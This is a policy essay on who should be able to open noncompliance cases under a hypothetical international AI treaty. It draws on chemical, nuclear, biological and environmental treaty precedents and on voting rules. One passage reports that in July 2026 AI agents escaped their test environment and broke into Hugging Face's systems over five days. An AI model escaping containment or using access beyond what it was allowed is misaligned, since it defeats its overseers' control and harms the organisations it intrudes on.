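# Who Should Trigger Noncompliance Proceedings under an International AI Treaty

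## What does it mean to trigger a noncompliance proceeding?

In a noncompliance proceeding, the members of a treaty establish whether one of them has broken it and decide how to respond. Treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and the ozone layer all have some version of this process. A treaty that limited dangerous AI work, for instance by capping the size of the models anyone may train, would need one too. Governments have not agreed on such a treaty, but drafts exist, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California.

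A noncompliance procedure has no effect until someone starts it, so diplomats have good reason to contest who gets that right when they draft the treaty. A hostile government could use the right to harass a rival. If only cautious people hold it, they may not use it, and the treaty's limits could lapse in practice without a vote to drop them.

### The stages of a case

Suppose a treaty caps the size of AI training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. A data centre in a member state begins to draw far more electricity than its declared work would need, and somebody notices. At this point the suspicion has no legal effect, and the person who noticed can write it up, leak it or do nothing.

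A *trigger* is an act or event that obliges a treaty body to open a case. It might be a formal complaint by another state, a report by the monitoring agency's director general, a meter reading above a set level, or a submission by an engineer who works at the site. A complaint is not a trigger if the treaty body can decline to open a case.

Many designs then have a *filter*, a vote or review that can stop the case. The outcome of a vote can depend on whether the rules require a set number of votes to continue the case or to stop it. Suppose the vote is held by a governing board of 35 member states, and 15 want the case to continue, 10 want to stop it and 10 abstain. The case ends if the rules require 18 votes to continue it, but goes on if they require 18 votes to stop it.

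Fact-finding comes next. The secretariat, meaning the agency's permanent staff and inspectors, asks the accused state for an explanation, reads records and may visit the site. It then produces a technical account of which chips ran, at what load and for how many days. The *finding* is a separate step, the formal decision that the state has broken the treaty. The governing board usually makes this decision, and its members have allies and trade interests. *Referral* then sends the case to the UN Security Council; the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the word "report" for this. Finally, the Council decides whether to impose sanctions, ask for more information or do nothing, and no treaty body's finding binds it.

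Real treaties merge some of these steps and skip others. In a few, penalties take effect at the last step unless a vote blocks them. Under the "snapback" mechanism, for example, UN sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.

### Informing, opening and deciding

Triggering a noncompliance proceeding means opening a case, which is separate from supplying information and from deciding the case. A treaty can give these three powers to different parties, as a criminal court does with witness, prosecutor and judge, but arguments about who should "enforce" an AI treaty tend to conflate them. An engineer who sends power logs to the agency has supplied information, but a case opens only if someone with the power to trigger one takes it up. A government that files a complaint has opened a case, even if its information came from a newspaper article. Neither the engineer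 nor the government has decided the case.

Distinguishing these powers answers some objections. A disgruntled employee who could trigger a proceeding still could not bring a state before the Security Council alone, because a filter, an investigation and a vote would come first. The distinction also makes other problems easier to see. The right to send information is of little use if the recipient can ignore it, and a body that both opens and decides cases can avoid a public vote on an awkward case by never opening it.

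### What the UN Charter already allows

Any state can accuse another at the Security Council, with or without an AI treaty. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any UN member bring to the Council's attention a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction. Under Article 27, the Council's fifteen members decide procedural matters, including what goes on the agenda, by nine votes, and the five permanent members cannot veto them. In January 2022 two permanent members, Russia and China, voted against a meeting on the Russian troops near Ukraine's border, but ten members voted for it and the meeting went ahead. Getting nine votes can still be difficult. In March 2018 a proposed briefing on human rights in Syria won only eight, and the formal meeting did not take place.

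Before the Security Council can impose sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 27 requires nine votes and no veto for both the determination and the sanctions. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but that rule does not apply to Chapter VII decisions. Any permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself, including China and the United States, the two leading AI powers.

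A treaty trigger would add to what a state can already do by writing to the Security Council under Article 35 of the UN Charter. Such a letter relies on whatever evidence the accusing government's intelligence services are willing to release, while a treaty case can include inspectors' measurements. A treaty can also require the accused state to explain itself and open its sites by a deadline, which a letter to the Council does not. Finally, the treaty can require its governing board to report a finding to the Council, so that the case comes from an institution rather than a rival state.

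These additions correspond to weaknesses described in *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report on the Council and AI from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI risks and that existing mechanisms struggle to attribute responsibility. It also judges that the implications of AI for threat determinations under Article 39 remain underdeveloped. A treaty's inspectors could do much to provide expertise and attribute responsibility. The treaty could help only indirectly with Article 39, because its members cannot tell the Council what to regard as a threat. If the proceeding were against a permanent member, most of the trigger's value would have to come before the case reached the Council, from the investigation and from a finding that other governments could act on by themselves.

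### AI diplomacy in late 2026

No AI treaty in force has a clause that refers violations to the Security Council. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traced its negotiation and expected that exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity would limit its effect. Many European governments had preferred broad membership to an ambitious text, and American officials pressed for it to cover only public-sector uses of AI. China did not take part. The treaty protects human rights and democracy but largely exempts the companies that carry out training runs, so it is no model for policing those runs.

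Elsewhere, governments have mostly talked. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) reviewed 2025 diplomacy for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and found that many of the conversations were still focused on agreeing on terms and identifying concerns. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where a new international scientific panel released its preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

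The Security Council did not hold its first formal meeting on AI until July 2023, and its second followed in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first session specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise more accessible, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

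The session followed incidents over the summer. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days in its forensic timeline.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, briefed the ambassadors along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest list of their requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face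 suggested mandatory sharing of the full records of what agents do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to a treaty procedure. He proposed verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Nearly all of these proposals concern the supply of information. In Xinhua's account, none of the four proposed who should open a case against a state or who should judge it.

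Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more supportive of the UN and criticised American technology policy and exclusive technology blocs. In the speech carried by Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu called for a global governance framework with broad consensus and the UN as the main channel. Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai.

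A government can support the UN as a forum without consenting to inspections. At another Council debate on 24 November, reported in Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, and Beijing could invoke that principle against an intrusive inspection in China. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the September session, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls over AI. Three of the five governments with a veto, the United States most clearly, have thus given some reason to doubt that they would accept a strong referral clause.

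The same week, after Xi Jinping's state visit, Washington and Beijing announced a narrower agreement to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

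As described, the channel would only carry information. A government would use it to report its own problems, no third party would receive the alert, and no one would have to open a case. It could still be useful to a later treaty, because two governments that have agreed on what counts as a serious incident have partly defined a trigger. The commercial rivalry remains, however. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

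### Police patrols, fire alarms and four tests

Two terms from a 1984 study of the US Congress are useful for comparing triggers. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that people who accused Congress of neglecting its duty to oversee federal agencies were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. In a "police patrol", the overseer chooses a sample of an agency's activities to examine, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In a "fire alarm" system, the overseer sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms, because patrols spend much of their time on conduct that troubles nobody and miss violations outside their sample, while alarms shift much of the work of monitoring to the people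 who care.

A system that relies on complaints, though, needs someone who can see the violation and wants to report it. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), Xinyuan Dai developed this kind of reasoning to explain why some treaty organisations monitor their members directly while others leave the work to outsiders. Dai's answer depends on whether the victims of a violation can easily observe it and whether their interests align with those of their own government. Trade meets both conditions, because an exporter who runs into an illegal tariff knows at once and has a government ready to take up the complaint. Victims of torture also know, but their own government is the violator, so they need a way to complain without going through it. With a secret weapons programme, there may be no victim until it is too late, so inspectors have to look for violations themselves.

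Some AI violations injure a particular party, and others do not. Hugging Face, like an injured exporter, had evidence in its logs and good reason to publish it. An oversized training run in a closed data centre injures nobody in particular while it is under way, and the people best placed to notice it work for the company responsible. If a treaty relied on injured parties to report violations, break-ins would be reported but the training run would not.

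There are four possible triggers for a noncompliance proceeding: other states, the agency's staff, automatic thresholds, and developers, employees or members of the public. The questions to ask about each include who has the relevant information and who has a motive to speak or stay silent. A government may know a great deal but say nothing, to protect an ally or an intelligence source. Motives also matter for automatic thresholds, because they rely on numbers that companies report.

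Speed also matters. The Hugging Face break-in lasted five days, whereas a large training run can take months. With a route that depends on a governing board's quarterly meeting, the board might catch a training run in progress but could only review a five-day break-in after it had ended.

The remaining test is how much harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected state is in violation, *M* the harm from missing a real violation and *F* the harm from accusing an innocent state. Assuming that opening a case would expose any real violation, it is worth opening when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if the two do equal harm, it is 50 per cent.

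*F* also changes from stage to stage. A confidential request for an explanation does little harm to an innocent state, so weak evidence can justify it, whereas sanctions do great harm and require near certainty. This favours making proceedings easy to start but findings of noncompliance hard to reach. The argument is weaker if the early stages leak, because an AI company could lose customers, or expose trade secrets to inspectors, long before any board voted on whether its government had complied.

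## Should states be able to accuse one another?

Arms control treaties usually leave it to member states to open a case against another member. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, is a strict example because only a member state can initiate an investigation. The convention's agency is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) says that allegations of chemical weapons use are growing, but that OPCW staff "cannot initiate any investigation".

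There are good reasons to give governments the same right in an AI treaty. They have satellites and intelligence services that no international agency is likely to match. A government that suspected a secret training run could photograph the site's cooling plant and power lines, trace shipments of chips and perhaps recruit an engineer. It would also have a motive to act, because its own population would be among those in danger.

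Governments are also unlikely to give up the right to accuse one another, and if they did, they could still make accusations outside the treaty, or use force. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that they should have asked for an inspection under the convention instead, partly because the choice of one target was questionable. The three governments chose not to use their right to complain, but without it they would have had no treaty procedure available to them.

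One objection is that most governments have neither spy satellites nor a large AI industry, and might learn of an illegal training run from the news. Another is that governments that know more may keep quiet about an ally or a chip supplier. The complaints they do make may then reflect existing quarrels more than the seriousness of the violation.

### Twelve environmental cases

States seldom complain about one another under environmental treaties. Many of these treaties have a compliance committee, which reviews whether members are keeping their commitments, and most of these committees accept complaints by one state against another. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* (2024) found that states had brought only twelve such complaints, before three committees. Nine came under the Espoo Convention, on the environmental assessment of projects with effects across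 borders, two under the Aarhus Convention, on public access to environmental information and decisions, and one under the Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases.

In all nine Espoo cases, the accuser was a neighbour worried about a particular project. Montenegro, for example, complained in 2019 about an Albanian hydropower plant on a river the two countries share. The Aarhus cases were also between neighbours, with Romania accusing Ukraine over a canal in the Danube delta and Lithuania accusing Belarus over a nuclear power plant.

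Only the Kyoto case concerned a shared interest rather than a local injury. In 2006 South Africa, acting for a large group of developing countries, complained that fifteen states were six months late with their progress reports. The committee dismissed most of the complaint on procedural grounds. Its rules did not clearly allow a state to act for a group or to accuse several states at once. South Africa had also not named the fifteen states in its submission, although it had sent each of them a copy. Latvia and Slovenia had handed in their reports by the time the committee closed their cases, so the complaint may have had some effect even though it failed.

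This pattern fits Dai's argument that complaints work best for violations with a visible victim, which an oversized training run lacks.

*State-to-State Procedures* suggests, but does not test, several reasons for the low numbers. Governments see a complaint as a hostile act, and they fear a "boomerang effect", in which the accused state retaliates by examining the accuser's record. A state that has suffered no direct harm has trouble gathering evidence. Even a successful accuser may get only a recommendation, which the treaty's members can reject. In the negotiations over the Paris climate agreement, some governments refused to consider a state trigger at all, and its supporters dropped it.

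The chapter concludes that international courts are a better place for states to take environmental disputes, and that the committees' state-to-state procedures should become more like those of courts. This would help with the weak evidence rules and uncertain outcomes, but less with the boomerang effect, which could be strong between the United States and China because both have companies likely to train models close to any cap. Court proceedings are also slow, and a training run could be over well before a judgment.

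### Votes to stop an inspection and votes to start one

Suppose a state does decide to accuse another and asks for an inspection. Two weapons treaties have nearly opposite rules for what happens next.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out a milder option. A state can demand an explanation, directly or through the convention's 41-member Executive Council, and the other state has ten days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can have the director-general assemble a group of experts to examine the available information. The convention encourages states to seek an explanation before requesting an inspection but does not require them to.

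A state that wants an inspection sends its request to the Council and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete and must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only by a three-quarter majority of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

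Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the Council's 41 members, which means 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it. (The number is ten if only one of the two states is on the Council, and eleven if neither is.) Those nine may abstain or fail to get instructions from their capitals in time, whether or not they believe the accuser. The accused state therefore has 12 hours to persuade 31 governments, and the inspection may go ahead even if the accuser persuades no one.

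The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires a state that accuses another to base its request for an inspection on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, on a government's "national technical means", such as satellites and seismometers, or on both. A defector's testimony would not be enough by itself, and a similar clause in an AI treaty would rule out complaints based only on leaks from a company.

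The director-general informs the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. If both are on the Council, the accuser needs votes from 30 of the other 49 members. The accused can block the inspection by getting 20 of them to vote no, abstain or stay away, which the treaty lets them do for any reason.

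Once an inspection is under way, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members, 26 of 51, votes within 72 hours to end it. Abstentions therefore cannot end an inspection, although twenty of them can be enough to prevent one.

The difference between the two treaties matters most when many governments want to avoid taking sides. Suppose 20 of the 49 voting members abstain because they depend on both the United States and China for trade and technology. Their abstentions would stop the inspection under the test-ban rule, but guarantee that it went ahead under a three-quarters rule like that of Article IX.

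### Why states have not asked for inspections

No state has used either procedure. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection as of July 2025. Nor had any member requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other formal procedure.

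OPCW members still accuse one another. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of habitually using prohibited chemicals. Russia regularly makes similar accusations against Ukraine, and in November it was hoping for a visit by OPCW experts in 2027, as Fenin (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*.

When governments have wanted an investigation, they have preferred ad hoc missions. OPCW staff have carried these out in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Some of these governments asked for help investigating an attack on their own soil, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury. Such an invitation avoids a confrontation, but it gives experts access only to the victim's evidence, not the suspect's laboratories. Under an AI treaty, invited missions would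 be better suited to investigating a break-in than a secret training run.

Lack of use may also have weakened the formal procedure. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspection teams could use. The OPCW warned that gaps like these could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly.

Governments most likely avoid requesting challenge inspections because they fear that an inspection would find nothing, which would embarrass them and seem to clear the accused. They may be readier to act when they can be confident of the result, as Britain, France and Germany were in 2025 when their complaint brought back UN sanctions on Iran. The threat of inspection may also deter violations, making requests unnecessary, but the growing number of allegations makes this hard to believe as a full explanation.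 The voting rule cannot be the main obstacle, because it strongly favours the accuser.

### Russia's complaint about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Article V lets members call a meeting to discuss a suspected violation, and Article VI lets them complain to the Security Council. States had called only one Article V meeting before 2022. It followed Cuba's 1997 accusation that the United States had sprayed crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and it ended without a conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*.

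After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia stepped up its allegations that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, gives a detailed account of the case. Russia sent questions to Washington in June, found the reply inadequate and called a meeting under Article V, which took place in September. It pointed to four things:

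- an American patent that it said could have uses in biological warfare;
- collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with the main local diseases;
- a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- American funding for Ukrainian laboratories under a programme to reduce weapons threats.

Ninety states attended, fewer than half of those entitled to. Besides the United States and Ukraine, 42 states rejected the allegations. Eight supported Russia's use of the procedure or said it had raised questions that needed answers, but none alleged a violation. Twelve took neither side, and 25 left no public record of their views.

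On 24 October Russia made the first ever complaint under Article VI of the convention. A state that complains must supply "all possible evidence", and members must cooperate with any investigation the Security Council starts. But the Arms Control Association's *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022) noted that the convention does not explain how such an investigation would work. Russia submitted a 310-page dossier, which according to Lentzos contained the same information it had presented in September. Russia proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members, including itself and the United States, which would report within 28 days of the vote.

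The proposal needed nine votes, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explained beforehand, but it got two, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto.

The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) gives the members' reasons. Mexico said Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any formal investigation, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on triggers and methods before the Council set a precedent. Norway objected that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. China said Russia's questions had gone unanswered and that a fair investigation could settle them.

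Lentzos concluded that thirteen of the fifteen members considered the evidence inadequate. That count may be too high, because India and the United Arab Emirates gave procedural reasons for abstaining and Kenya spoke only in general terms. Gabon, which had called for an investigation six days earlier, abstained without making a statement.

Under a rule like that of Article IX, the investigation might have gone ahead. Three quarters of fifteen is 11.25, so stopping it would have taken twelve votes. With Russia and the United States unable to vote, every remaining member except China would have had to vote against it. Some of those that abstained would probably have been unwilling to do so.

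Inspectors would then have gone to a country at war because of a dossier that had convinced very few governments. They might also have shown that the allegation against the laboratories was false. Instead, it failed without any neutral examination of the sites. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

The dispute later damaged the convention. At its review conference later that year, according to The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation*, Russia blocked any mention of the September meeting or the Council's vote in the final document. As a result, the conference did not complete a formal review of how the convention was operating. Lentzos points out that nothing prevents Russia from complaining again. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state that abuses the right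 to an inspection may have to pay part of the cost.

### When only two or three states can detect a violation

Many countries can record the tremor from an underground nuclear explosion. Detecting a concealed training run might require satellite images, knowledge of chip shipments and intercepted messages, so far fewer countries could do it. The United States and China probably could, and perhaps one or two others.

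A violation is more likely to go unreported when few states can detect it. Suppose that *n* states, not counting the violator, can see a violation, and that each files a complaint with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them files is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 10 per cent, thirty observers would produce a complaint 96 per cent of the time, but a single observer only 10 per cent. The 96 per cent is too high, because allies tend to stay silent together. If only the United States and China can detect violations, only those two can report a third country, and each is the only state that can report the other. They could also reach an understanding, spoken or not, to ignore each other's violations.

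Other governments would also find it harder to know whether to believe a complaint. Suppose they put the chance of a violation at 5 per cent before the complaint. They expect the rival to complain in 80 per cent of cases with a violation and 40 per cent of cases without one. By Bayes' rule, the complaint should raise their estimate only to 9.5 per cent. If they expected a complaint in just 4 per cent of cases without a violation, their estimate would rise to 51 per cent.

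If missing a violation does nine times as much harm as a false accusation, opening a case requires a 10 per cent probability of a violation. The unreliable rival's complaint falls just short of that. The reliable rival's complaint would justify a case even if the two errors did equal harm. Governments therefore have some reason to protect their reputation for accuracy, but only if inspections show which of their complaints were false, and in 2022 there was no inspection.

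Choosing a voting rule would also be difficult. Under the test-ban rule, the accuser would have to convince 30 governments that could not check its evidence. It would have to reveal how it got the information or ask them to trust it, unless it could share the information privately with the agency's staff. Under the Article IX rule, it could keep its sources secret, but the United States and China would each have an almost unrestricted right to send inspectors into the other's data centres. Neither is likely to agree to that, even with managed access to protect trade secrets. A treaty could use both rules. A demand for an explanation or records would go ahead unless three quarters of the board objected, and a site visit would need a majority in favour.

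A treaty could also give more states the means to complain. The test-ban treaty entitles every member to the raw data from its monitoring stations, so a country without satellites could base a request on the same readings as the United States. If an AI agency shared its measurements of electricity use at large data centres, Kenya or Chile could spot a discrepancy and file a complaint. Either would still have to be willing to accuse a country it may depend on for access to AI.

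## Should the agency's own staff be able to start a case?

If the agency's own staff can start a case, no government has to accuse another. Kenya or Chile could leave a suspected violation to the director general, who would report it to the governing board. The IAEA's Statute gave nuclear inspectors this role in 1957, and they have used it in enough cases to show its strengths and weaknesses.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

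The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who must pass the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy any noncompliance it finds, and must report it to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The director general's report therefore starts the case, and the Board makes the finding and the referral.

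The agency also has a safeguards agreement with each state it inspects, and most of these follow a standard text. Paragraph 19 of that text requires less evidence than Article XII.C, because the Board can act if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone into weapons, even if inspectors have not proved a violation. It also requires less of the Board, which "may" report to the Security Council but does not have to. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

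Article III.B.4 of the Statute offers another route. The agency must notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence that arises in the agency's work, whether or not anyone has found noncompliance. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) suggested that this route would suit a case with strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence.

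Lawyers disagree about which text governs. The agency's legal office concluded in 2003 that the Board could choose whether to report a finding to the Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's inspections department, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the Board must report a finding, but noted that the Statute sets no deadline. Under either reading, then, a Board that does not want to report a state can delay.

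A suspicion also passes through several levels of staff before it reaches the Board. According to Findlay, an inspector briefs a section head, who reports to a division director and to the deputy director general for safeguards. The deputy director general then decides whether to take the matter to the director general. Officials at each level may try to settle it with the state first. This is sensible, because most discrepancies come from broken equipment or similar problems, which the Board's 35 member governments do not need to hear about.

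It also leaves a lot to the judgment of officials. In the early 1990s inspectors in North Korea found a 60-gram difference between the nuclear material they detected and the amount the government had declared. The agency's threshold for a "discrepancy" was 100 grams. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to tell the director general anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more undeclared material. After some debate the staff did so, and the suspicion proved correct. A rule that relied only on the threshold would have kept the case from the director general.

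The power to report a state can be useful even when the director general does not use it. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at an Egyptian site in 2007 and 2008, Egypt's ambassador sent the agency an angry letter accusing it of incompetence or bad intentions. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general and himself Egyptian, threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's earlier failures, and a conciliatory letter arrived within days.

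### Eight states reported, six found in noncompliance

By 2015 the secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violating their safeguards agreements, and the Board found six of them in noncompliance. The table is based on Findlay's record of the cases.

| State | Director general's wording | Board's decision | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Noncompliance | Noncompliance, 1991 | Council was already handling the case |
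| Romania | Noncompliance (oral report) | Noncompliance, 1992 | For information only |
| North Korea | Noncompliance | Noncompliance, 1993 | Yes |
| Libya | Breach | Noncompliance, 2004 | For information only |
| South Korea | Failures to report, "serious concern" | No finding, 2004 | No |
| Egypt | Repeated failures to report, "concern" | No finding, 2005 | No |
| Iran | Breach | Noncompliance, 2005 | Yes, in 2006 |
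| Syria | No such term | Noncompliance, 2011 | Yes |

South Korea told the agency in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of older experiments, including some on separating plutonium. The government said it had not known about any of them. In Egypt's case, the agency's staff noticed references in scientific journals to undeclared materials and work, some of it up to 40 years old.

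Goldschmidt called the Board's decisions on the two countries "unfortunate precedents". He argued that both had plainly failed to comply, and that South Korea had also turned inspectors away from a laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003. The Board could have reported them for information only, as it did with Libya. Libya faced no sanctions as a result of that report, and the United States lifted some of its own sanctions on Libya the following month.

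Peter Jenkins, who was Britain's governor on the Board, defended the decision on South Korea in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. The experiments had stopped, nothing suggested the government wanted a weapon, and later events supported the view that the case posed no threat to peace. Jenkins conceded that a formal finding would have been better for the system. Some American officials had another reason to avoid one, because they did not want an ally treated like Iran.

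In both cases the staff reported what they knew, and the Board chose not to make a finding. Iran later used the inconsistency to argue that its own referral was unlawful.

### Iran and the word "noncompliance"

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had hinted to the agency about undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s, but the group's allegations were specific and public, so the agency could act on them. ElBaradei raised them with Iran in September, and Iran agreed to an October visit but did not let inspectors in until February 2003. Iranian officials then admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant, but argued that they did not have to declare it until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

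The United States wanted the Board to find Iran in noncompliance at once. US officials pressed ElBaradei to use the word "noncompliance" in his first written report, in June 2003, because under the Statute a finding seemed to send the case automatically to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany soon began negotiating with Iran and wanted to avoid a finding during the talks.

ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use the word "noncompliance". As Findlay explained in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016), they advised that he could decide whether and when to report noncompliance and what to call it, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. His November 2003 report therefore described Iran's "breaches" of its obligations. The Board used the same term and did not refer the case. The secretariat also avoided the word "noncompliance"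 in the later cases of Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria.

There were respectable reasons for this. A director general who accuses a state on weak evidence, and then loses the vote, damages the agency. A state may also cooperate more if the agency has not yet condemned it. ElBaradei himself also feared another war, after the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 while inspectors were still asking for more time. And he feared that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea had just done.

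Australia's delegation and others complained that a technical report contained political judgment. Findlay thought the decision was right, because it left the accusation to governments and preserved the secretariat's reputation for neutrality. But once the word had legal consequences, ElBaradei would have helped one side or the other whether he used it or not. The underlying problem was that the trigger seemed to require a verdict from the staff.

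Goldschmidt proposed treating any special report on a single state as a report of noncompliance unless the director general said otherwise. One objection is that staff would then write fewer special reports and put awkward facts in the annual summary instead. Goldschmidt thought this unlikely, because a cover-up could ruin the agency if it came out. The Iran case gives some reason to doubt him. After two years of written reports on Iran, the Board received only oral ones in the first half of 2005, while a European deal with Iran was under way.

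An AI treaty could avoid the problem by listing facts that staff must report, such as a refused visit or an unexplained gap between declared and measured computing. The director general would report the gap without having to say whether it broke the treaty.

The European deal collapsed in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. On 24 September the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but postponed the referral. It held off again in November because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. Iran rejected the offer and in January began removing the agency's seals from its equipment. In early February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. The finding came more than three years after the press conference, the referral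 over four months after the finding, and sanctions another ten months later.

### Should the Board make political judgments?

The International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, a panel set up by Australia and Japan, criticised this delay in 2009. It argued that the IAEA should apply technical criteria consistently and leave the political consequences to the Security Council.

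Jenkins replied in *Staying Credible* that the Statute is right to give the finding to a political body. Board members had asked whether each case mattered for international peace and security, which is what the Council needs to know. Waiting in 2003 had allowed time for talks and secured a promise from Iran to suspend enrichment. Members might also use a precise definition of noncompliance to excuse a dangerous case that it did not cover.

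Jenkins also opposed letting the director general make findings. In the weeks before the September 2005 vote, ElBaradei, then the director general, openly tried to stop the Board from finding Iran in noncompliance. Jenkins wrote that if the decision had been ElBaradei's, Iran would most likely have avoided a finding, despite what the inspectors had reported.

This is a good argument for separating the power to start a case from the power to find noncompliance. ElBaradei opposed a finding, but he still gave the Board the inspectors' evidence, so the Board could reach its own view. It also suggests that no one person should have sole power to start a case. An AI treaty could let the chief inspector send a report straight to the governing board if the director general had held it for more than, say, 30 days.

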